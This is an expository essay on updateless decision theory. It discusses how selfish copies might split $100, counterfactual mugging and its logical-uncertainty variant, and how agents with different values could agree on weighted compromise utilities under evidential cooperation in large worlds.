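Agents that aren't identical may disagree about who should get most of what they gain by cooperating. Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without a fair, or at least agreed, method of division. He assumes there is a single such method but doesn't specify it, since the Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't require it.

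### Can an updateless agent want money for itself?

The sum for the $100 averages over two outcomes of a coin flip, only one of which will happen. The sum for the numbered rooms looks similar, but it averages over two copies that both exist. One has $7 and the other has nothing, and each copy is uncertain only about which one it is. This is indexical uncertainty, or uncertainty about one's own place in the world, and Dai doubted that expected utility could handle it.

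*Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* concerns a standard assumption behind expected utility. The assumption is that an agent prefers A to B if and only if it prefers "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to "B with probability *p*, otherwise C". This is reasonable when *p* is the probability of a possible world, because if A happens then C doesn't, so C should not affect how good A is. But if *p* is the probability of being in one room rather than another, A and C can both happen, and one may affect the value of the other.

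Dai gives an example with two vaccines. A machine copies a sleeping agent, and the original and the clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives the person who presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The agent doesn't know which vaccine works and wants at least one of the two people to get a working vaccine. Both should press C, because then they get different vaccines.

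An agent can't easily reach this answer by valuing the result in each room separately, because "I get vaccine A" has no fixed value. It is useful if the other person gets B but adds little if the other person also gets A. The agent could instead value complete results, such as "we both get vaccine A". But these are the same whichever room the agent is in, so the probability of being in a particular room no longer affects the decision. Dai concluded that this probability would need a new meaning within some extended decision theory.

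The objection applies only partly to purely selfish copies, because $50 is worth the same to one of them however much the other has. It does apply to copies that dislike unequal outcomes, because $100 is worth less to them if the other copy has nothing. Anyone who adds a premise about fair outcomes to the argument for equal shares therefore has to assign values to complete divisions, and can't work out one copy's share separately.

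UDT assigns value to complete outcomes, which makes selfishness hard to express. A history of the world might record that copy 1 has $100 and copy 2 has nothing, but not which copy is "me". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says that UDT avoids the problem of indexical values by implicitly assuming that the agent has none. Humans apparently have them, and he regards what to do about this as an open problem.

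He had looked for a way to build a selfish agent in *Where do selfish values come from?* and described three designs:

1. The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions.
2. The agent's utility depends on the state of the world and never changes, but it includes a detailed description of the agent, whose welfare it favours.
3. The agent starts by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

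An agent of the first kind keeps the $100, because it will never perceive the benefit of sending any. Before the toss, an agent of the third kind cared about both copies and would have chosen to share. Once it sees that it has won, it stops caring about the copy that lost. Dai says that neither design is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with either design would want to change it if it could examine it. For example, the egoist at the copying machine wants its future self to give two units to the other copy, but if it remains an egoist, that self will take one unit for itself.

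The second design is consistent, but it removes the conflict between exact copies. If the machine copies the agent, it also copies the description. A description that fits only copy 1 makes both copies want copy 1 to have the money, so copy 2 will send everything if it wins. A description that fits both makes each copy care about both of them. In either case the copies have the same preferences, so they have no reason to argue about shares.

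Dai thought this design couldn't explain human selfishness anyway, because people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One commenter replied that they don't need a description if they can point to themselves. A number in a computer's memory can refer to a position in a file, and the same number will pick out different data on another computer. In the same way, "me" can refer to whoever is thinking it. This works for copies that already exist, but it helps less when an agent is choosing a policy before the machine copies it, because "me" could refer to either of two people afterwards.

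The agent could avoid later conflict by giving both copies a utility function that adds up their separate satisfactions. On the square-root scale, an even split would score √50 + √50, or about 14.14, against 10 if the winner kept everything, so both copies would prefer the split even after seeing who had won. But they would no longer be selfish, and the agent would have settled the division by changing what they want.

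Dai considered what an agent should do if observation has already made it selfish. Judging by its present values, an AI of the third kind would freeze them so that later observations couldn't change them. If it had just won the $100, it would freeze a preference for keeping it. A human might instead decide that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and try to restore her earlier ones. If she restored her values from before the toss, she would share the money, and if she restored those from before her first observation, she wouldn't be selfish at all. Dai didn't know which course was right. The even split is best by the agent's values before the toss, but a winner who no longer holds those values may see no reason to act on them.

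## Should an instance that already holds the gain still share it?

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) puts a single agent in almost the same position as the copy that wins the $100. Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent's choices, says it has tossed a fair coin. On heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

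Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and being one that refuses is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs the agent $100. Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. It learned about the game and the result at the same time, so it had no chance to sign a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. He also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so hardly any other version of the agent collects the $10,000.

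The winning copy faces a similar choice. If the toss had gone the other way, a program that shares would have made the other copy send this one $50. The program they both run links the two outcomes, as Omega's prediction does in Nesov's game. In both cases, the agent must decide whether to give up money for the sake of an outcome it knows didn't happen.

### Why TDT refuses and UDT pays

A TDT agent sets the output of its computation, which determines both its own act and Omega's prediction. But the prediction affects what Omega pays only if the coin lands heads. The agent averages over outcomes given what it knows about the rest of the universe, including that the coin landed tails, so it gives heads no weight and values paying at −$100, compared with $0 for refusing.

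Yudkowsky thought in 2009 that the agent should pay, but said he had no general theory that implied this. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists TDT's answer as undefined. It also attributes to Yudkowsky the argument that an agent should pay if the game will be repeated, because paying makes a later $10,000 more likely. A CDT agent could accept that argument too, but the argument doesn't apply to a game played only once.

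A UDT agent considers a program that covers both results:

```
def world(coin):
    answer = S("tails: will you pay $100?")
    if coin == "tails":
        return -100 if answer == "pay" else 0
    else:
        return 10000 if answer == "pay" else 0
```

On tails, the agent itself runs *S*. On heads, Omega runs *S* on the same input to predict what the agent would have done on tails. The agent gives each result its original weight of one half, so paying has an expected value of $4,950. Even UDT1 chooses to pay, because the program calls *S* on only one input.

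### Binding oneself in advance

The main argument for paying appeals to reflective consistency, the idea that an agent shouldn't want to change how it makes decisions. It has three steps:

1. An agent that considers such games in advance expects to do better if it is disposed to pay.
2. It would therefore bind itself to pay if it could.
3. A theory of rational choice shouldn't need this kind of correction, so the agent should pay even if it never bound itself.

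The first step depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 only to agents that would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game. It expects $4,950(1 − *p*) if it is disposed to pay and $10,000*p* if it is disposed to refuse, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%. Even if meeting Omega makes an updateless agent sure that it isn't facing No-mega, it can't set *p* to zero, because it judges policies by its earlier beliefs.

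The second step is true of both CDT and EDT agents if they can bind themselves early enough, but the third is more controversial. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. A causal theorist can reply that committing and paying are different acts with different effects. Committing before Omega makes its prediction gives the agent an even chance of $10,000, while paying after the toss gets it nothing. Similarly, a person can think fire insurance is worth buying and still decline to pay last year's premium on a policy she never took out.

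Another commenter defended paying by imagining that Omega appears after heads and says it would have given the agent $10,000 if it hadn't predicted a refusal. The agent would wish it had been disposed to pay. The commenter added that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y arises. This is right about what having a disposition involves, and Hofstadter made the same point about players who roll a die and then ignore it. But the agent can reply that after tails it no longer has any use for the disposition.

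Defenders of paying can also change the game so that refusing loses money however the coin lands. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on either result and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900, and one that never pays gets nothing. This makes a stronger case for paying, because the agent doesn't have to give up anything for an outcome that didn't happen. The changed game is less helpful for the division of the $100, however, because a copy that shares after winning gets nothing in return.

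### Good dispositions and bad acts

Many philosophers would accept the first two steps and reject the third. According to Schwarz, standard lore in decision theory is that it would sometimes be better to be irrational. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. FDT advises against paying because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone already being blackmailed, since "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table."

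The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent that is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. The copy holding $100 knows exactly how much it will have if it keeps the money or shares it, so under this principle it should keep the money.

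MacAskill argues that FDT violates this principle disastrously in a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right one costs $100, and the left one is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note confirming that she predicted this. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, an agent following FDT takes the left box, because if its algorithm chose that box, there would almost certainly be no bomb.

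MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT by evaluating acts and agents separately. If other people can tell what sort of person someone is, it may be best to be a person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting is the right act in each of them. He sees no contradiction in this, because he is calling the disposition rational and the act it leads to irrational.

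Demski replies in the comments that UDT evaluates policies by the probabilities used to set up the problem. By those probabilities, taking the left box saves $100 almost every time, at a far smaller risk of death than driving across town to save the same amount. In his view, a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it, and people should judge agents on the whole setup.

MacAskill criticized this standard in response to Demski's comments on a draft. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill thought judging by her earlier beliefs would require her to choose avocado. Demski points out that, by those earlier beliefs, the policy "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" has higher expected utility than always choosing avocado, so an updateless agent would choose hummus too.

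Another commenter notes that the description of Bomb leaves out what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty left box, an agent that sees a bomb there knows the predictor has made a mistake. UDT can then recommend taking the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. FDT and UDT give the troubling advice only if the simulation also sees a bomb.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. Schwarz prefers to compare agents that face the same decision problem, regardless of how they got there. By that test, a blackmail victim who pays does better than one who refuses. FDT's defenders also count how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes in a world like ours if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice correct. He adds that FDT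 agents would do worse if someone set out to punish them.

With square-root utilities, a copy that wins the $100 gets a utility of 10 from keeping it all and 7.07 from sharing it, so keeping is better for winners. But sharing is better on average across winners and losers, with a utility of 7.07 compared to 5 for keeping.

### Agreements that nobody made

Philosophers debated a similar question about dispositions before UDT existed. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier compared straightforward maximizers, who always do what is best for themselves, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with others they expect to cooperate, even when they could gain by cheating, provided the terms are reasonably fair. If people can often tell which kind of agent they are dealing with, constrained maximizers get more opportunities to cooperate and do better overall. Gauthier concluded that it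 is rational to be a constrained maximizer, and argued that acts expressing a rational disposition are rational too. Schwarz says that FDT closely resembles this proposal and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, and criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for discussing neither.

Derek Parfit had already described a problem for this inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that whatever he does under its influence is rational. A defender of UDT can reply that the drug stops the man from deliberating, while an agent that pays Omega does so because it has deliberated. But someone who thinks the agent's reasoning is mistaken can still regard that reasoning as useful, just as the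 drug is.

Paying in counterfactual mugging is also harder to justify than keeping one's word in Gauthier's usual cases. A constrained maximizer that keeps its word has normally gained something from being trusted, whereas the agent facing Omega after tails has gained nothing and never will. This kind of difference matters in Gauthier's later paper "Assure and Threaten" (1994), which argues that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. An agent can therefore have reason to keep a promise that secured someone's help, but not to carry out a threat that failed to deter anyone.

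UDT doesn't make this distinction. LessWrong's article on updateless decision theory gives the example of Alice, who threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. If Bob is unlikely to steal from someone who carries out her threats, then under UDT she should carry out the threat when he does steal, since she will rarely have to. Under Gauthier's later test, she shouldn't. By the same test, the agent should refuse to pay Omega and the winning copy should keep its $100, because both would have been better off without a plan to pay.

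Ronald Dworkin raised a different problem in a 1973 essay on John Rawls, who had argued that principles of justice are those people would choose without knowing their own positions. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know what it was worth. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have accepted that price on Monday. Dworkin thought that if the terms of an imaginary agreement are fair, something other than the agreement must make them fair.

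The comments on Nesov's post include a more sympathetic example. A company sells lottery tickets for $100 each and has two left, one of which will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob uses his own money to buy one for you, and it loses. One commenter thought you should pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you would also be investing in the friendship and encouraging Bob to do such favours again, but Nesov's game excludes these reasons.

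An updateless theorist can accept Dworkin's point, because UDT doesn't assume that the agent made a promise. Omega responds to what the agent's program does, and the agent has a disposition to pay or refuse even if it never agreed to anything. Dworkin's objection is harder to answer if the case for paying depends on loyalty to an earlier self, because an earlier self that had never heard of Omega never asked for that loyalty. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recasts LessWrong's advice as something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration from outside decision theory.

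### Before the toss or before the copying?

Someone who accepts the argument from reflective consistency must also decide which earlier viewpoint matters. LessWrong's article treats Omega's prediction as a simulation of a copy Omega has made of the agent. If a CDT agent can commit before Omega makes the copy, it will commit to paying, because this affects what the copy will do. If its first chance to commit comes after the copying but before the toss, it will refuse. An EDT agent will commit at any time before it learns the result, if it regards its choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

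The same is true of the $100. A CDT agent that cares about both of its future copies can commit them to sharing before the machine runs. Once the copies exist, a selfish CDT copy that promises to share a win is only giving money away, while an EDT copy expects its duplicate to make the same promise. CDT copies could still sign an enforceable contract before the toss if it took effect only when both had signed. But the winner would then have to share because of an actual agreement, whatever it thought of UDT.

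The agent in Nesov's game learned about the game and the result together, so it was never in a position from which paying was worth $4,950. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5s in the calculation come from. They come from Omega's statement that the coin was fair. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* discusses a formal version of the game in which the agent cares equally about the two possible worlds "by fiat". An agent that cares only about the world it is in would need some other reason to weight the two worlds equally.

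### When the coin is a digit of pi

The agent could also choose from an even earlier viewpoint, before it knew certain mathematical facts. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega says that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would pay on an even digit. An agent that can't calculate the digit should think it equally likely to be odd or even, so the expected value of a policy of paying is again $4,950.

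The agent might hope to win either way by calculating the digit and paying only if it is odd. It would keep its $100 if the digit were even. If the digit were odd, predicting its behaviour directly would never reveal a refusal, because the agent would never find that the digit was even. Nesov prevents this by having Omega replace the result of the program's test for oddness with "false" and then run the rest of the program. The edited program refuses to pay, so the agent gets nothing when the digit is odd.

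A commenter asked what Omega would do if the question were whether the number 1 is even. Omega would have to change the program much more extensively, and the commenter argued that no particular change would be objectively correct. This is again the difficulty of supposing something mathematically false. It doesn't arise if Omega only considers what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, because anyone can run the program on that input. Dai suggested that editing might give the agent a reason to pay, because if its calculation comes out even, it can't tell whether the digit really is even or Omega has edited its program.

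*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues for paying by imagining an AI that writes a second program to play the game. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the second program will be able to, and the AI will receive any winnings. For the AI, writing a program that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept that bet, so it should write a program that pays even if the program finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. The post concludes that a reflectively consistent agent seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a set of initial probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after disproving some of them. The post calls this conclusion startling and asks whether there is any way to avoid it.

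Whether the AI should pay depends on how much it knows when it writes the program. If the question were whether 1 equals 1, the AI would already know the answer and have no reason to write a program that pays. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) says that an agent unable to calculate the result should agree to pay. Another commenter on the 2012 post worried that the date when an agent's priorities are fixed may be arbitrary. Two updateless agents might fail to coordinate just because their builders chose different dates.

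Suppose the copies know their numbers, and copy 1 gets the $100 if the digit is even. Copy 1 wins, calculates the digit, and finds that copy 2 could never have won. Given what copy 1 believed before the calculation, a policy of sharing was as good as it would have been with a coin. But if copy 1 had known the digit from the start, it would have had no loss to insure against.

### Four reasons to act as UDT recommends

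In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), Julian Stastny distinguishes four reasons for an agent that isn't already updateless to behave as if it were. These reasons support paying in different cases.

The agent may have made a general commitment to act in whatever way it would have wanted to commit to at that time. This gives it no reason to pay if Omega arrives before the commitment, a situation Stastny calls being "born into" the problem. It may also matter whether the agent followed CDT or EDT when it made the commitment. If Omega had already made its prediction by then, a former CDT agent refuses because its commitment couldn't have affected the prediction, but a former EDT agent can still pay because it regards the commitment as evidence of what Omega predicted. Two copies that resolved to share before the toss have this kind of reason to share, while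 a copy that came into existence already holding the money does not.

An agent that uses EDT or TDT may also pay without any earlier commitment if it cares about what happens in the world where the coin landed the other way. This doesn't work for an ordinary CDT agent. Stastny thinks it makes little sense to care about a world in which a digit of pi is different, since no such world is possible. He also assumes preferences that don't depend on which person the agent is, so his account doesn't directly cover a copy that wants the $100 for itself.

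The third reason is that the agent may be Omega's simulation. If it is, its payment leads to $10,000 for the real agent. If the agent thinks this has probability *s* and cares about the real agent's money, paying is better when 10,000*s* is greater than 100(1 − *s*), which means *s* is more than about 1%. Even a CDT agent born into the problem can reason this way. But the simulation might care about something else, such as staplers when the real agent wants paperclips, and then a CDT agent would have no reason to pay. A commenter on Schwarz's post used a similar argument against submitting to blackmail, and Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself. The simulation argument doesn't apply to the winning copy, because nobody has to simulate it to decide whether to give it money.

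Stastny finds the fourth reason the most persuasive. An agent may adopt UDT because it has rejected the alternatives, particularly their reliance on probabilities about who and where it is. This could lead a copy to share even if it never committed to doing so. But the agent still has to choose prior beliefs for judging policies, and Stastny notes that nobody knows how to choose them. These beliefs can determine how much the winning copy should send. With the square-root utilities, its best policy is to send $50 if its prior gives it an even chance of losing the toss, but only about $1.22 if that chance is one in ten.

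## How can linked agents with different values compromise?

Two exact copies can agree on a policy for dividing $100 because they rank the policies in the same order before either knows its position. Agents with different values may disagree even then. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld asks how such agents could compromise if their decisions are linked. He considers a universe so large that it contains many agents who reason alike, want different things and will never meet. Some of them care about what happens in places they can't reach. One might want less suffering everywhere but live where there is hardly any left to prevent. Another might want interesting art everywhere but live among plenty of art and much suffering. Each would get more of what it wants if they worked on each other's goals. Oesterheld called this kind of cooperation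 multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), and later writers call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

### When does helping others pay?

The simplest case is a symmetric one. Suppose *n* agents always choose alike. Each can either produce an amount *b*ₛ of utility for itself, or produce an amount *b*ₒ for each of *k* agents drawn at random from the group. If one agent chooses to help, all *n* do, and each time it has a *k*/*n* chance of being among those who benefit. It therefore expects

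*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒ = *k**b*ₒ

and should help whenever *k**b*ₒ is greater than *b*ₛ. With *k* = 1, an agent should give up 10 units for itself to produce 11 for a stranger. Its own values get no priority, although it cares about nothing else.

The size of the group cancels out. It also doesn't matter how many agents outside the group would never help anyone, because none of the help goes to them. An agent doesn't need the agents it helps to be able to repay it, as long as its choice is linked to the choices of others who can.

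The calculation assumes that utilities are comparable, that all the agents face the same options, and that benefiting one of them doesn't harm another. It also assumes a perfect link. If the link is weaker, let *c* again be the chance that another agent helps if this one does, and *d* the chance that it helps if this one doesn't. In a large group, helping is worthwhile when (*c* − *d*)*k**b*ₒ is greater than *b*ₛ. If *c* exceeds *d* by only 0.1, helping others has to produce more than ten times as much as helping oneself.

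This difference has to be large among agents with different values, since agents with the same values have nothing to trade. Oesterheld thinks it can be, because the question of whether to cooperate looks much the same whatever an agent's goals are. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are much more strongly correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, agents are least correlated with those they could gain most from trading with. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts the argument for cooperating in theory but questions whether it should change what people do, because they would need to know what their counterparts value, how common each set of values is, and which actions would serve those values.

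### Three players and six cakes

Even a perfect link may not be enough if the agents' positions differ. Oesterheld shows this with a game he calls superrational cake cutting. Three players who reason very similarly own some strawberry and vanilla cakes, and each cares only about the cake she eats. They know one another's tastes but can't communicate. Each player sends each of the others a box, which may contain cake or be empty, and opens the boxes she receives only after sending her own.

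| | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Starts with | Utility | After redistribution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 5 |
| Player 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry | 4 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 vanilla | 2 |

Under causal decision theory, each player should keep everything, which leaves them with utilities of 3, 3 and 1. Oesterheld suggests the redistribution in the table, which makes everyone better off. Infinitely many other divisions do too, and some are better still. For example, if player 1 swapped her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes after this redistribution, her utility would rise from 5 to 6 and player 3 would lose nothing.

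The players' similarity doesn't determine which division they should aim for. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, "cooperate" means the same thing for both, so each copy knows what its own cooperation implies about the other. It is much less clear what player 2 will do if player 1 sends her half a strawberry cake, which loses player 1 half a unit of utility and gives player 2 two units. Player 2 could match the sacrifice by sending back half a vanilla cake, or match the benefit by sending a whole one. If a player could assign probabilities to what the others send, given what she sends, she would only have to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Oesterheld thinks the differences between the players make these probabilities hard to assign, even if their decision algorithms are identical.

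The differences also make it unclear who deserves what. But symmetry is a matter of degree. If one player gained slightly more than the others from mutual cooperation, it might still be obvious that everyone should cooperate.

### One utility function for everyone

Oesterheld's remedy is for the players to agree, without communicating, on a compromise utility function, *u*\*, and for each to do her part in the plan that maximizes it. The players then all follow the same rule, even though it requires them to pack different boxes.

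He puts one condition on *u*\*. If every player likes one gamble at least as much as another, *u*\* must rank it at least as high. This looks weak, but a version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that it determines the form of the function. If the players maximize expected utility, and *u*\* is itself an expected utility function, then *u*\* must be equivalent to a weighted sum

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ

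in which no weight needs to be negative. "Equivalent" means that the two functions always lead to the same choices. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, however, and a player could satisfy the condition by giving all the weight to herself.

The weighted sum is easiest to use when each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's actions. The compromise function then splits in the same way, so each player can maximize her own part without predicting what the others will do. Oesterheld expects this to be common among agents too far apart to affect one another. One exception is an agent who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere in the universe, because the value to her of another agent's proof depends on whether anyone else has found one.

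In such cases, agreeing on *u*\* may not be enough to coordinate the players. In Oesterheld's variant of Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, if exactly five of twenty players reply, those five receive a billion dollars each. Otherwise, nobody receives anything. A compromise function that adds up the winnings is highest when exactly five players reply, but it doesn't determine which five. As in the original dilemma, the players have to randomize. The best they can do independently is to each reply with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time.

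### Why not favour oneself?

An agent might accept a compromise function but still give its own values extra weight. Oesterheld replies that linked agents will then favour their own values too, and all of them will miss some of the gains. Suppose two agents in symmetric positions each give their own utility a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of 0.8. Each can take 10 units for itself or give the other 12. Each values the other's 12 units at only 9.6, so both take the 10, when both could have had 12. A smaller bias would prevent fewer trades, but any bias prevents those where the advantage of helping the other agent is small enough.

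Oesterheld was "moderately confident" that every biased compromise wastes some possible gains, but he had no formal proof. Treutlein (2023) proved this for a class of cases in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. His theorem assumes that utilities are sums of separate contributions and that each player's trade-offs between one agent's utility and another's change smoothly. Under these assumptions, if any two players maximize weighted sums of the agents' utilities with different relative weights, some other combination of actions would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

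A player who maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' utilities keeps trading one agent's utility for another's until the exchange rate matches her weights. If two players use different weights, they stop at different rates, which leaves room for a trade. For example, one player might be able to give up a unit of Alice's utility to produce two units for Bob, while the other can give up a unit of Bob's to produce one for Alice. If both do this, Bob gains a unit and Alice loses nothing.

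Treutlein's theorem doesn't require the shared weights to be impartial. Three players who all gave player 1's utility ten times the weight of the others' would also reach an efficient outcome, and player 1 would benefit. Oesterheld's case against bias therefore still depends on the link between the players. Player 1 can't bring about this outcome by favouring herself, because players who reason as she does will also favour themselves.

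An agent that weights everyone's values impartially also doesn't have to spend equal effort on everyone's goals. If it hardly knows what some distant agents value, those values will have little effect on its decisions, however much weight it gives them.

### Which weights are neutral?

Harsanyi himself proposed giving every utility function the same weight. He supported this with the idea of an original position, a choice made behind a veil of ignorance. The difficulty is that equal weights mean nothing until the utilities are in common units. On the exchange rates in the table, the unweighted sum is

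(*s*₁ + 2*v*₁) + (4*s*₂ + *v*₂) + (*s*₃ + *v*₃)

where *s* and *v* are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla each player receives. A strawberry cake adds most to this sum if player 2 gets it, and a vanilla cake adds most if player 1 gets it. Player 2 therefore gets both strawberry cakes, player 1 gets all four vanilla cakes, and player 3 gets nothing. The total utility rises from 7 to 16, but player 3 had a cake before the compromise and now has none.

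The result also depends on the scale of each player's function. Multiplying player 2's function by 100 doesn't change her preferences, since she still likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, but maximizing the unweighted sum would then give her all six cakes. According to Oesterheld, leaving out the weights only replaces the problem of choosing weights with the problem of choosing scales.

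A common way to choose the scales is range normalization, which sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. It doesn't help player 3. Getting all the cake would give players 1, 2 and 3 utilities of 10, 12 and 6 respectively, so range normalization divides each player's utilities by that number. A vanilla cake is then worth 0.2 to player 1 and about 0.17 to player 3, so player 1 still gets all the vanilla. Player 2 still gets all the strawberry.

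Oesterheld objects that range normalization gives some agents no reason to take part. If a millionaire and a beggar have different goals and the compromise counts them equally, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's goals and gets very little in return. Even agents with equal resources may do badly. Suppose one agent cares almost entirely about an outcome that is rarely attainable, while another divides all outcomes into good and bad. In most decisions, the options differ very little on the first agent's scale, so the compromise nearly always serves the second.

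If an agent adopts range normalization because it stands to benefit, its link to the other agents doesn't give it reason to expect that they will all do the same. Its choice is poor evidence about what agents harmed by the rule will do.

Oesterheld therefore looks for weights that give everyone the same expected gain. In its simplest form, the gain to player *i* is

E[*u*ᵢ | everyone maximizes *u*\*] − E[*u*ᵢ | no compromise]

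This requirement is awkward to meet in the cake example. With most weights, each flavour has a single best recipient, so at least one of the three players gets no cake. All three can get cake only if players tie for a flavour, meaning that the weighted sum is the same whichever of them gets it. Weights of ½, ¼ and 1 create a tie between players 1 and 3 for vanilla and between players 2 and 3 for strawberry. One division that maximizes this sum gives player 1 about 2.29 vanilla cakes, player 2 about 1.14 strawberry cakes, and player 3 the rest. Each then gains about 1.57 over her starting utility. But the division that leaves player 3 with nothing maximizes the same sum, so the players would need another rule to choose between them. Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist when small changes in the weights produce only small changes in what each player expects. That condition is more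 plausible for agents who face many uncertain decisions than for players dividing six cakes.

The requirement still involves comparing the players' utilities, but mistakes do less damage than in an unweighted sum. Suppose the players measure player 2's utility in units twice as large, which halves her numbers. She now needs more cake for the same measured gain, so her share rises to about 1.44 strawberry cakes. The other two get a little less, but everyone still does better than without a compromise.

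It is also unclear what the compromise should be compared with. Oesterheld's formula compares universal cooperation with no cooperation. An agent deciding whether to cooperate might instead compare the outcomes it expects from cooperating and from defecting, or ask what its own participation adds to a compromise among everyone else. The last comparison creates a problem for values that many agents hold, because an agent that knows another with the same goals is already taking part may gain nothing by joining. The compromise already includes those goals. Oesterheld suggests making the gains proportional to the resources behind each set of values.

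He thought variance normalization was one promising line of research. This method scales utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein later showed, however, that it can leave a player worse off than no compromise at all.

### Should agents set the weights before they know their position?

A player's expected gain depends on what she knows, so weights that give equal gains today may not do so tomorrow. Oesterheld illustrates this with two agents who will share control of a distant cake machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. On the first day they know the machine makes only one flavour, but not which. On the second day they learn it makes vanilla, and each must press one of two buttons. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the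 other agent. They can't communicate, but they reason identically about compromises.

On the first day their positions are symmetric, so the natural compromise is *u*₁ + *u*₂. This sends all the cake to whichever agent likes it more. On the second day, agent 1 might prefer 2*u*₁ + *u*₂, which makes a vanilla cake count equally whoever gets it. Each agent then sends cake to the other because of the extra 20%. Suppose the self-serving button sends one cake, and both flavours were equally likely at first. The agents' utilities are then:

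| | Agent 1, given vanilla | Agent 2, given vanilla | Either agent's expectation on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent serves itself | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both use the weights from the first day | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Both set new weights on the second day | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

(The last figure assumes that the agents would have adjusted the weights in the opposite direction for strawberry.)

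The case for keeping the original weights is that each agent does best by its own values if both settle the weights on the first day and never revise them. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to this. He calls information that would shift the weights potentially harmful, and thinks it would be important to persuade other agents to become updateless before they learn it. He doubts that the weights would shift much in practice, because an agent would need reliable knowledge of its counterparts' opportunities throughout the universe to know that a compromise was bad for its values overall.

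The case for new weights is that agent 1, like the copy that has won the $100, now knows it would give something up and get nothing in return. The new weights give both agents more than they would get by serving themselves, so both have a reason to accept the weights even after learning the flavour.

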